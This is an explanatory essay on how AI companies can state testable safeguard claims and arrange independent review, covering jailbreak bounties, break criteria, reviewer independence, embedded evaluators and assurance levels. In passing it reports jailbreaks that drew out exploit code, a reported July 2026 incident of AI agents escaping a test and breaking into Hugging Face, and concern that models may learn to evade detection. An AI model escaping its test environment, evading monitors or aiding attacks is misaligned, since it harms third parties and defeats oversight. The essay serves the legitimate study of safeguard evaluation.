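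Sharma and colleagues derived each part of this definition from the attacker they feared most, a non-expert trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He can't check the answers himself, so he needs a reliable method. The work has many steps, so he needs answers to most of his questions, and those answers must be detailed because general knowledge won't get him through any step. To illustrate the effect of having many steps, they use a deliberately simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, his chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is only 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). A real attacker could retry the steps that failed, so this figure is too low to use as an estimate.

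The bounty's terms can be set beside the encryption game:

| | Encryption game | Anthropic's 2024 bounty |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | The full method, but not the key | A description of the system's architecture, access to the guarded model and ten forbidden questions |
| What he may ask | Encryptions of any messages | Anything; for most of the programme he could also submit a second time after learning which answers had counted |
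| What counts as winning | Naming the right message noticeably more often than by luck | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all ten questions |

An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the average answer from a version of the model without safeguards. The more questions a participant got answered, the more Anthropic paid for the report. Nobody won the full prize, but that result depends on the criterion. A method that got nine of the ten questions answered would arguably fit the definition, since nine in ten is a vast majority, but would not have met the bounty's terms. The safety non-profit FAR.AI sets a lower threshold. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so eight out of ten would be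 enough.

An AI model marked the answers against lists of expected points, and Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the marking rather than beaten the filters. For instance, long, rambling answers earned points even though they weren't much use. Whoever writes a break criterion should therefore test the marking on a few sample answers before the review begins.

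### The UK institute's principles

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out a five-step process. Developers first state what their safeguards must achieve. They then list the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in showing third parties the final justification.

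The first step is to turn a rule for users into a requirement for the system. "Users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to" do so. The change is necessary because the company could blame the user for breaking the original rule, whereas with the new wording, an attack using the model shows that the safety claim is false. AISI adds that naming the threat actors and any assumptions is valuable.

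Even the second sentence isn't ready for testing, because it sets no threshold and no limit on the attacker's effort. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* covers this problem, including what developers should measure and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. Its answer is the example by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

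Suppose a company wants to expand a chat service from 10,000 trial users to ten million. It begins with "our filter keeps dangerous knowledge out of the wrong hands". A reviewer can't test this, because he doesn't know which knowledge or whose hands. The company tries again with "the filter stops users from getting answers to forbidden questions". Now a single answer is enough to refute the claim, and the company already knows that a skilled person can get one. Its third attempt is something it believes and a reviewer can attack:

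*The filter will stop any outsider with ordinary access and 100 hours from getting full answers to more than 2 of 10 forbidden questions by one method.*

A reviewer refutes this claim by producing three full answers with one method in 100 hours or less. The company and the reviewers could still argue afterwards about what several of the words mean, so they agree on the meanings first.

| Words in the claim | What the two sides agree |
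|---|---|
| The filter | Version 4, guarding a named model on the public chat service, and refusing no more than 1 in 200 harmless requests |
| Any outsider | One successful reviewer refutes the claim, however many others fail |
| Ordinary access | A paid account that any member of the public can open |
| 100 hours | One person's logged working time, including preparation |
| Full answer | At least 80% of the points that specialists listed in advance |
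| 10 forbidden questions | Outside specialists choose them, and nobody changes them after the start |
| One method | Written instructions that another person can apply to each question, in at most five tries, without knowing the answer |

The company adds that it will use the result to decide on the expansion, and that the claim expires after six months or as soon as anyone changes the filter or the model. An umpire employed by neither side will judge the answers.

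Suspended accounts complicate the count of hours. If the company keeps banning reviewers, they spend the review opening new accounts, but if it never bans them, the test is easier than real life. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling the reviewer when he would have lost one, and adding the time he would have needed to replace it to his hours. A separate test measures how long that takes.

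The company also needs a reason for choosing 100 hours. Clymer and colleagues compare the time an attacker spends getting past the safeguards with the time the answers save him. If the answers would save him 300 hours of work, having to spend 100 hours will not deter him, and the company should be testing a stronger claim. Someone who knows what a person could do with two answers should scrutinize the limit of two questions in the same way.

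### What the wording leaves out, and who should decide

The claim doesn't cover an attacker who combines methods. With five methods that each unlock a different pair of questions, he could get all ten answers without refuting the claim. Sharma and colleagues recognised this problem and also counted how many questions each participant had answered across all his reports. The claim also doesn't cover a method that gets three quarters of the points on every question, because none of the answers would be full.

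The claim also excludes many attackers, including employees, thieves who copy the model, customers with special access, teams with thousands of hours, and anyone who spends ten minutes using a method that took a stranger 500 hours to find. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer tries to address that last case by buying jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. And since the claim is only about forbidden questions, it doesn't cover bad medical advice given to an honest user.

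Some exclusions are reasonable. AISI's principles leave out the security measures that prevent model theft, which need different tests. Anthropic has published a list of the harms that the filters on one of its models are designed to prevent and those they are not. Readers can use such a list to check whether another safeguard covers each excluded attack. Unwritten exclusions are more dangerous because everyone can assume that someone else is handling them.

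The company shouldn't decide on the exclusions alone, since it gains from a claim that is easy to defend. MIRI (2024), an AI safety research institute, told the US government that developers should not set risk thresholds alone. IAPS (2024), a think tank, went further and recommended giving third parties enough authority to decide the methods and scope of an evaluation. But outsiders with complete control could set a standard that no system can meet. A workable compromise is for the company to draft the claim, for specialists in the harm to choose the questions and challenge the exclusions, and for someone who is responsible for public safety and doesn't profit from the launch to approve the result. In some fields that person will be a regulator. Where there isn't one, an independent member of the company's board is a weaker substitute.

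### Claims drawn around the strong parts

A company can pass a review by limiting the claim to whatever it has built best, as the Victorian lock-makers did when they invited attacks on their locks but not on their safes. A company can also do this without intending to mislead. One report in Anthropic's 2024 bounty at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text briefly after the filter had flagged it as harmful. They set the report aside because the filter itself had worked.

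They were right to do so if the claim was about the filter, but if it was about the system, the participant had broken it. A company about to scale needs the claim about the system, because an attacker doesn't care which component let the answer through. Sharma and colleagues disclosed the episode and concluded that reviewers should test the surrounding software as well.

### Changing the criterion after a break

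In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight forbidden questions. Two days after it opened, the company announced separate prizes for getting through all eight and for doing so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants got through all eight. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, partly because he had to feed in parts of an answer to pass the last question. It ruled that the other two did not meet the definition in its contest guidelines.

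Anthropic appears to have acted in good faith. The distinction was in place before anyone succeeded, and the company paid all four participants, including two who had not qualified for a prize. But the criterion didn't clearly decide the borderline case, so Anthropic decided it, even though its own filter was being tested.

A disagreement with greater consequences followed in June 2026. Anthropic had released its model Fable 5 after thousands of hours of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, and had warned that narrower ones were likely. Three days later the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model, and Anthropic, which couldn't check its users' nationality, switched it off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities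 and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model and that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic's own criterion had not been met, but the government had never agreed to that criterion, and its letter gave no specific details of its concern. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* likewise describes officials as having improvised. The model returned on 1 July with a new filter that, according to The Decoder, also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

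The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three, for how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can use it and how easily someone can find it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Even when the scale is finished, someone will have to decide which score should stop a launch. The first score also depends on what other tools can do, so the same jailbreak may rate lower in 2028 than in 2026, and a claim that uses the scale has to include a date.

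Sometimes a criterion does turn out to be bad, as when long answers score well without being useful. The company should then publish the result under the original criterion first, followed by the result under the new one and the reason for the change, so that readers can judge whether the change was fair.

### Claims too narrow to matter

The system in Anthropic's 2024 bounty refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on the company's chat service, including many harmless requests. No company could sell a service like that. A filter that refused everything would also have withstood the attacks, which is why the worked claim above limits the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic later built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the bounty's participants had not attacked that version.

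The choice of attacks can also make a claim too narrow. FAR.AI's tests combine publicly documented techniques, so a model that passes has withstood only attacks its developer could have looked up. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor and says that meeting it does not make a model secure. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it criticizes AI companies for usually measuring their safeguards against their own previous model. That comparison lets a company truthfully claim an improvement even if anyone could break the previous model.

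OpenAI's challenge for its two downloadable models had a different gap, because it asked for new vulnerabilities without saying which ones were already known. Weedon, who made that complaint, also asked who decides what counts as evidence. Under such terms, a company could reject any embarrassing report as already known, and the participant would have no way to check. Known flaws that nobody has fixed are also still dangerous, so a contest that found nothing new would be poor evidence that the models were safe.

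OpenAI may have had good reasons not to publish a list of working attacks on models that anyone could download. But it could have given the list to an umpire under seal before the contest opened, much as the arbitrators sealed Bramah's key. The umpire could then have checked each rejected report against it.

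## Choosing the reviewers and the terms on which they work

Once a company has written a refutable claim, it needs reviewers who are able to refute it and won't suffer for doing so. It also has to decide what to show them, how to pay them and what they may publish. Other industries have made these choices for decades, in quite different ways.

### Outside review in other fields

A British defence project usually has an independent safety auditor, a person or team from outside the project who gives an opinion on its safety case. Froome (2005), in *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, traces the role to a 1991 defence standard that he helped to write. Drafts of the standard used the term "assessor", as many engineers still do, but a committee changed it to "auditor" late in the drafting. Froome thinks the change has caused confusion, because an auditor might only check that a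 project followed its plan. He argues that safety is a property of the equipment, so the reviewer has to analyse the equipment too. Railway guidance recommended the same kind of assessment, with more independence and rigour for more dangerous changes.

NASA's independent verification and validation programme examines the software of its most critical missions. A second firm checks the designs of Britain's most complex highway bridges. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes advice from a standing committee of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Banks in the European Union hire attackers to imitate real criminals under the TIBER-EU framework, and an EU regulation, DORA, has required such tests at important financial firms since January 2025.

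| Form | Who reviews | Who pays | What they see | Can they stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety auditor (British defence and rail) | Engineers from outside the project | Usually the project, sometimes its contractor | Safety documents and the data behind them | No, but they can go to the safety authorities |
| NASA's verification programme | A separate NASA facility and its contractors | Mostly NASA centrally | Requirements, designs, code and test results | No, but they can take a dispute to NASA's safety chiefs |
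| Independent design check (complex British bridges) | Engineers from another firm | Usually the designer or builder | Drawings and specifications, but not the designer's calculations | In effect, because the approving authority wants their certificate |
| US reactor safety committee | Up to 15 experts, appointed by the Commission | The government | The application and the regulator's own analysis | No, but the public can read their advice |
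| Threat-led bank tests | Hired attackers, with a supervisor watching | The bank | What an attacker could learn, plus help if they get stuck | No, but the supervisor sees the result |
| Bounty | Anyone the owner accepts | The owner, for each qualifying flaw | Usually a user's view | No |
| Open contest | Anyone | The owner or a sponsor | A user's view or a published design | No |

The defence auditor follows a project from its first requirements, so he can object before anyone has built anything. But the project's leader may overrule him. This keeps it clear who is responsible for an accident, though it also lets a stubborn leader ignore good advice. If that happens, Froome says, the auditor should take unresolved concerns to the safety authorities. The auditor also has a duty to raise significant concerns that fall outside his contract.

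The reactor committee has no veto either, and relies partly on publicity. In 1956 it told the Atomic Energy Commission that nobody knew enough to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit could run there safely. The Commission approved construction anyway and kept the committee's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee permanent and requiring its reports on licence applications to be public. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. The law requires the committee to exist but does less to protect its influence, and in May 2025 a presidential order told the regulator to cut the committee's staff and work to the legal minimum.

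British rules for checking bridges grew stricter after several box-girder bridges collapsed during construction, including one at Milford Haven in Wales that killed four people in 1970. The designer and the checker don't exchange calculation sheets, which keeps the checker from repeating the designer's mistakes. This works well when engineers have accepted methods for calculating whether a structure will stand, but nobody has such a method for an AI model's safeguards.

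The bank tests come closest to adversarial review. An intelligence firm first studies who might attack the bank, and the testers then spend at least twelve weeks imitating those attackers on live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so it also covers how staff react. DORA requires a test at least every three years. The largest banks must always hire outsiders, while other firms may use their own testers for two tests out of three.

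Bounties and contests reach people a company wouldn't think to hire. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler flaws that take deep technical knowledge to spot. A company expanding a chat service from 10,000 users to 10 million could reasonably use both, but it would do better to start with a small expert team and open the bounty when that team stops finding much. Otherwise it will pay prizes for flaws the experts would have found anyway.

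### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for checking software, divides reviewers' independence into three parts. Reviewers have technical independence if they work out for themselves what could go wrong with a system they did not build. They have managerial independence if they report to someone other than the project's manager and choose what to examine, how and when. They have financial independence if the project's manager can't cut their budget.

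Reviewers can be independent technically, managerially or financially, and can easily have one kind of independence without the others. A consultant who has never seen the system before is technically independent, but he lacks the other two kinds if the project's manager hires him, sets his questions and decides whether to hire him again. NASA tries to provide all three. Its reviewers work at a facility in West Virginia, decide which parts of the software deserve most attention, and get most of their money from a central budget. This protects them from a project manager in a hurry, but not from pressure on NASA as a whole.

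Froome suggests a good informal test, which is whether a searching assessment helps or harms the assessor's career. He also warns auditors against rewriting passages they have criticised, as contractors often ask them to do, because they would then be responsible for part of the argument they are supposed to judge. They can explain what is wrong and point to published examples.

Froome would let a company refuse an auditor from a competitor, because a non-disclosure agreement can't make the auditor forget what they learned. Froome admits that excluding competitors makes it harder to find an auditor who knows the field. The Victorians took the opposite view and relied on a rival's desire to win. Both approaches made sense, because Hobbs saw only a keyhole, while a safety auditor may see everything. A company can still let a competitor attack a finished product from outside, under an umpire,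 without revealing the design.

People who work independently can still make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Reviewers who trained in the same places as the designers and read the same papers may overlook the same flaws. A company hiring two review teams should therefore look for different backgrounds as well as different employers.

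### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

A company that can't find a sceptic may assign someone to argue the sceptic's side. Psychologists and management researchers have tested this arrangement, which they usually call devil's advocacy.

In a 1990 statistical review, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in which participants typically had to make a business decision or a forecast. Some received an expert's recommendation, while others received the recommendation with a critique of it, a method called devil's advocacy. A third method, dialectical inquiry, set the recommendation against a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the recommendation alone, but dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage. Many participants were students working on short exercises, so the size of the benefit may not carry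 over to engineers with months of work to defend, though an appointed critic still appears to be better than none.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate is as useful as a sincere dissenter. Small groups discussed a problem while one member argued for a minority view. In some groups that member sincerely disagreed. In others he openly played devil's advocate, and the researchers varied what the rest of the group knew about his real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate, even one known to believe what he was arguing. In a related study that year, Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up more arguments for the view they already held.

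One likely reason is that nobody has to persuade a devil's advocate. His colleagues can listen politely, feel they have heard the other side and carry on. But Nemeth and colleagues measured what people thought of in a discussion, not how many flaws they found in a system. When reviewers attack a working system, their sincerity hardly matters, because the attack works or fails whatever they believe. It matters more when they criticise an argument, since the designers can then decide how seriously to take them. A company hiring people to criticise its argument should first ask what they think of its claim, and include at least one who doubts it.

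### How much to show the reviewers

Cryptographers settled their version of this question long ago. Kerckhoffs wanted military ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knew how they worked, because an army has to teach its system to many people, any of whom the enemy might capture or bribe. The army can change a key in minutes, but replacing the whole system takes years, so a safe design should depend on keeping only the key secret.

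NXP, a Dutch chip maker, relied on a secret cipher in its Mifare Classic card, which passengers used to pay for public transport in London and the Netherlands. By 2008, independent researchers had worked out the cipher from the chip and its behaviour and found that it was weak. NXP and its licensees had already sold roughly a billion cards. If NXP had shown the design to a few good cryptographers before selling any, they would probably have found the same weakness.

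The principle applies only imperfectly to AI. A filter has no short key that the company can change after a leak, and a description of how it works may help attackers for as long as the filter is in service. The company can reasonably keep the details from the public for this reason, but reviewers should still see them because they have far less time than real attackers. Two reviewers working 100 hours each put in 200 hours, while 10,000 users who each spend an hour trying to get past the filter put in 10,000. White-box access partly makes up for the difference by giving reviewers information that those users would eventually learn by trial and error.

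Anthropic gave unusually deep access to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers received:

- early versions of its filters before release
- models with no safeguards, some safeguards and all of them, so that they could develop an attack in stages
- documents on the design, known weaknesses, prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers
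- the score the filter gave to each attempt

The unprotected models also let testers check how harmful an answer was. During critical phases the two sides were in daily contact. Anthropic credits this access with helping the testers find serious flaws, and says that long collaboration uncovers more complex flaws than a single test does. This is the company's own account of a voluntary partnership, but the reasoning is convincing.

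Such deep access is better for finding flaws than for measuring how hard they are to find. An ordinary attacker can't watch the filter's score change after each attempt, so an outsider will need more hours than a government tester. To test a claim about outsiders with ordinary accounts, reviewers can first use full access to look for an attack. Someone who hasn't seen the design can then try to find and use a similar attack through an ordinary account.

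Other evaluators get much less access. METR, a non-profit that began as the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. It had remote access to the final model and a "railfree" version, could read the model's unedited reasoning, and received written answers to some questions about risk. METR was encouraged that OpenAI had detected and reported several kinds of misbehaviour. But it warned that later models might simply learn to avoid detection, and that a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

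### Payment

Paying only for success saves a company money but may not attract much effort. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Suppose a skilled tester expects to need 200 hours and thinks he has a one in ten chance of earning the full amount. His expected pay is $3,500, or $17.50 an hour, and he could probably earn several times that as a consultant. Some people will take part anyway, out of interest or to build a reputation, but the company can't know in advance how many hours of work it will get.

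With a fixed fee, the company knows in advance what the review will cost, but reviewers get paid whether or not they look hard. A sensible contract combines a fee for their time with a bonus for each break that an umpire confirms. The company should pay the fee whatever the report concludes. If it intends to hire the same reviewers again, it should commit to doing so before it sees the result, since otherwise they may soften their findings to get the next contract.

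A study of pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence that payment matters. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

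The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a central fund and how much from repeating their measurements. Checking the auditors may have mattered more than who paid them. AI evaluations are rarely checked this way, and they are much harder to repeat than a chimney measurement.

### Legal protection and silence

Anyone who attacks a system without permission may lose their account or end up in court. In March 2024 more than 200 AI researchers signed a letter asking companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, they complained that companies applied rules against misuse so broadly that the rules also deterred safety research.

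A review contract should list the systems, dates and kinds of attack that the company permits, and name someone the reviewers can call if a test goes wrong. The company can waive only its own right to sue, so if its model runs on another firm's computers, that firm has to agree to the tests as well.

Companies usually want reviewers to keep their work confidential. Anthropic requires bounty participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they took part, but without permission they may not disclose the test questions, details of the safeguards, or any jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic alone decides what counts as harmful enough to earn a reward, and it may use, share or publish whatever participants submit.

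Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but permanent secrecy about repaired flaws is harder to defend. In ordinary software security, researchers commonly publish once a company has had time to fix the flaw, and Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. Some repaired jailbreaks would still help people attack other companies' models, so the full method may have to stay secret for longer. But participants could safely publish the kind of flaw they found, how long it took to find and whether the company fixed it. Outsiders currently have no way to check that Anthropic judges reports fairly.

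In 2008 NXP asked a Dutch court to stop Radboud University from publishing an analysis that exposed a flaw in NXP's card. The judge refused, holding that any damage would come from selling a flawed chip rather than from the article about it. The researchers had worked on cards that anyone could buy. If they had signed a confidentiality agreement to get the design, they would probably have lost the case.

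METR did sign one for its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public post. In a footnote, METR said both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

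In its August report on an attack by OpenAI's agents, METR (2026) disclosed that, besides handling redactions, it had edited the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Some of those edits may have made the report fairer or clearer, but readers can't judge because they haven't seen the earlier draft. METR's candour is helpful, but it also shows the trouble with informal understandings. They work while both sides are friendly, but a reviewer most needs the right to publish when they aren't.

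### Embedded evaluators

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was one of the incidents that led AI companies to promise deeper outside review. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow.

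Six days later Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report. The following month it also made an agreement with METR. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, this gives METR "employee-like access" to offices, hardware and internal tools, with exceptions such as model architectures, which Anthropic thought too likely to leak.

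OpenAI had already tried a similar review from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The company had someone accompany the researchers and gave them devices that could not leave the building. They found several vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. But CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and that they could not independently disclose the redactions.

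On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe each party's role.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
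| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for early 2027; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
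| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine relevant code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only for the models and periods both sides have agreed on. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing it isn't technically feasible, but it has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

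Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something or redacts it, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms are better than the ones METR and Redwood had in the summer, because readers can see where evidence is missing, provided Apollo knows about the gap.

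### The dismissed researchers

Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying a manager told him, without giving details, that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. All three warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

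OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its statement, in which the company denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and that some of them had used disappearing messages with that person. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

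Nobody outside the company can settle this on the published evidence. Disappearing messages might suggest that they had something to hide, but people also have innocent reasons to avoid keeping records of sensitive safety discussions. Even if OpenAI was right about every fact, employees who work with outsiders now have reason to be careful. A company can reduce that fear by giving staff written rules before a review starts, covering whom they may talk to, through which channels and about what. If the company later dismisses someone over such contact, either side can use the rules to show whether that person followed them.

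### Objections about control and money

Several critics thought the November agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and selects the staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the criticism. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. The three dismissed researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat.

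OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and said it had developed the rules with the assessors to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. A pilot is a reasonable way to start, since neither side has done this often. Whether the pilot leads to more access should become clearer in 2027, when Transluce expects to study how test results affect model release decisions.

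The right to publish caused a separate dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI answered that it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms.

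Anthropic's distinction is understandable, because a new evaluator may not know which details are sensitive, but a new firm is also less able to resist pressure from an important client. The companies had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator depend on a single client. A longer deadline for publication, or an umpire who can see the disputed passages, would harm independence less.

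A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two were already business partners. According to Anthropic (2025), they formed a joint group in December 2025 to sell AI services and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture clearly does not meet that standard. A damaging report could make customers stop trusting Anthropic's models, which would hurt Accenture too.

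Anthropic agrees that the present arrangement shouldn't be permanent. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company eventually wants government or pooled money to pay for evaluators, and that it was discussing pilots in which non-profits such as METR would use their own funds. Anthropic also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Outside funding would help, though a non-profit that funds its own work still depends on the company for access. Anthropic's commercial partnership with Accenture would remain a conflict of interest even if someone else paid for Accenture's reviews.

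### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an evaluation need to know how much the evaluators had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

| Level | How much auditors can establish | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, mostly about a particular system and with heavy reliance on the company's information | A baseline for all leading developers |
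| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | A fuller examination of systems, staff and decisions, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out deception by the company that would change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

An audit's level describes how confident readers can be in its conclusion, not how safe the system is. An auditor might reach AAL-2 and conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

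Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors, much as one does for accountants who audit American listed companies. Because an AI system can change within days, each conclusion would lapse when one of its stated assumptions stopped being true. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, organisations that could get more work if companies adopted it. Even so, the case for labelling the depth of an audit is strong.

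OpenAI's November agreements offer more internal information than an ordinary pre-release test, which is a step towards AAL-2. But as long as OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees, Apollo can't rule out deception, which AAL-4 would require it to do.

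## Reviewing the argument for safety

Reviewers can start examining the written safety case while the company is still arranging their access to the working system. They need little more than the documents and time to think, and they can use what they find to decide which parts of the system to attack first.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The writers of a safety case split its top claim into narrower claims until a test report, a calculation or an inspection can support each one. Engineers often draw the result as a tree. In the Goal Structuring Notation, developed at the University of York, rectangles hold claims, circles hold evidence, and parallelograms hold the reasoning for splitting a claim. According to *Computer-assisted safety argument review*, 75% of British military aircraft have a safety case in this notation.

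A reviewer can quickly see from the tree which claims have no evidence under them, but judging whether the evidence is any good is much harder, because an arrow from a worthless test looks the same as an arrow from a sound one. For that, someone has to attack the argument while its author defends it. In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence wrote this into its safety standard, instructing projects to keep challenging the evidence and arguments "in an attempt to refute them" for as long as the system was in use.

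### Three kinds of defeater

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein explain the kinds of defeater using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A critic might object that Tweety is a penguin, which contradicts the claim directly (a rebutting defeater), or that Tweety is really a bat, which makes the evidence false (an undermining defeater). The critic might also object that Tweety is too young to fly, in which case the evidence is true but doesn't support the conclusion (an undercutting defeater).

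For the chat filter, a working jailbreak would rebut the claim. Finding out that the testers had attacked last year's version would undermine the evidence. If the testers were beginners, that would undercut the inference that attackers will fail because the testers did.

The remedy depends on the kind of defeater. After a rebuttal, the company has to repair the system or narrow the claim. If the evidence is bad, it can repeat the test properly. If the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim, repeating the test with more beginners won't help.

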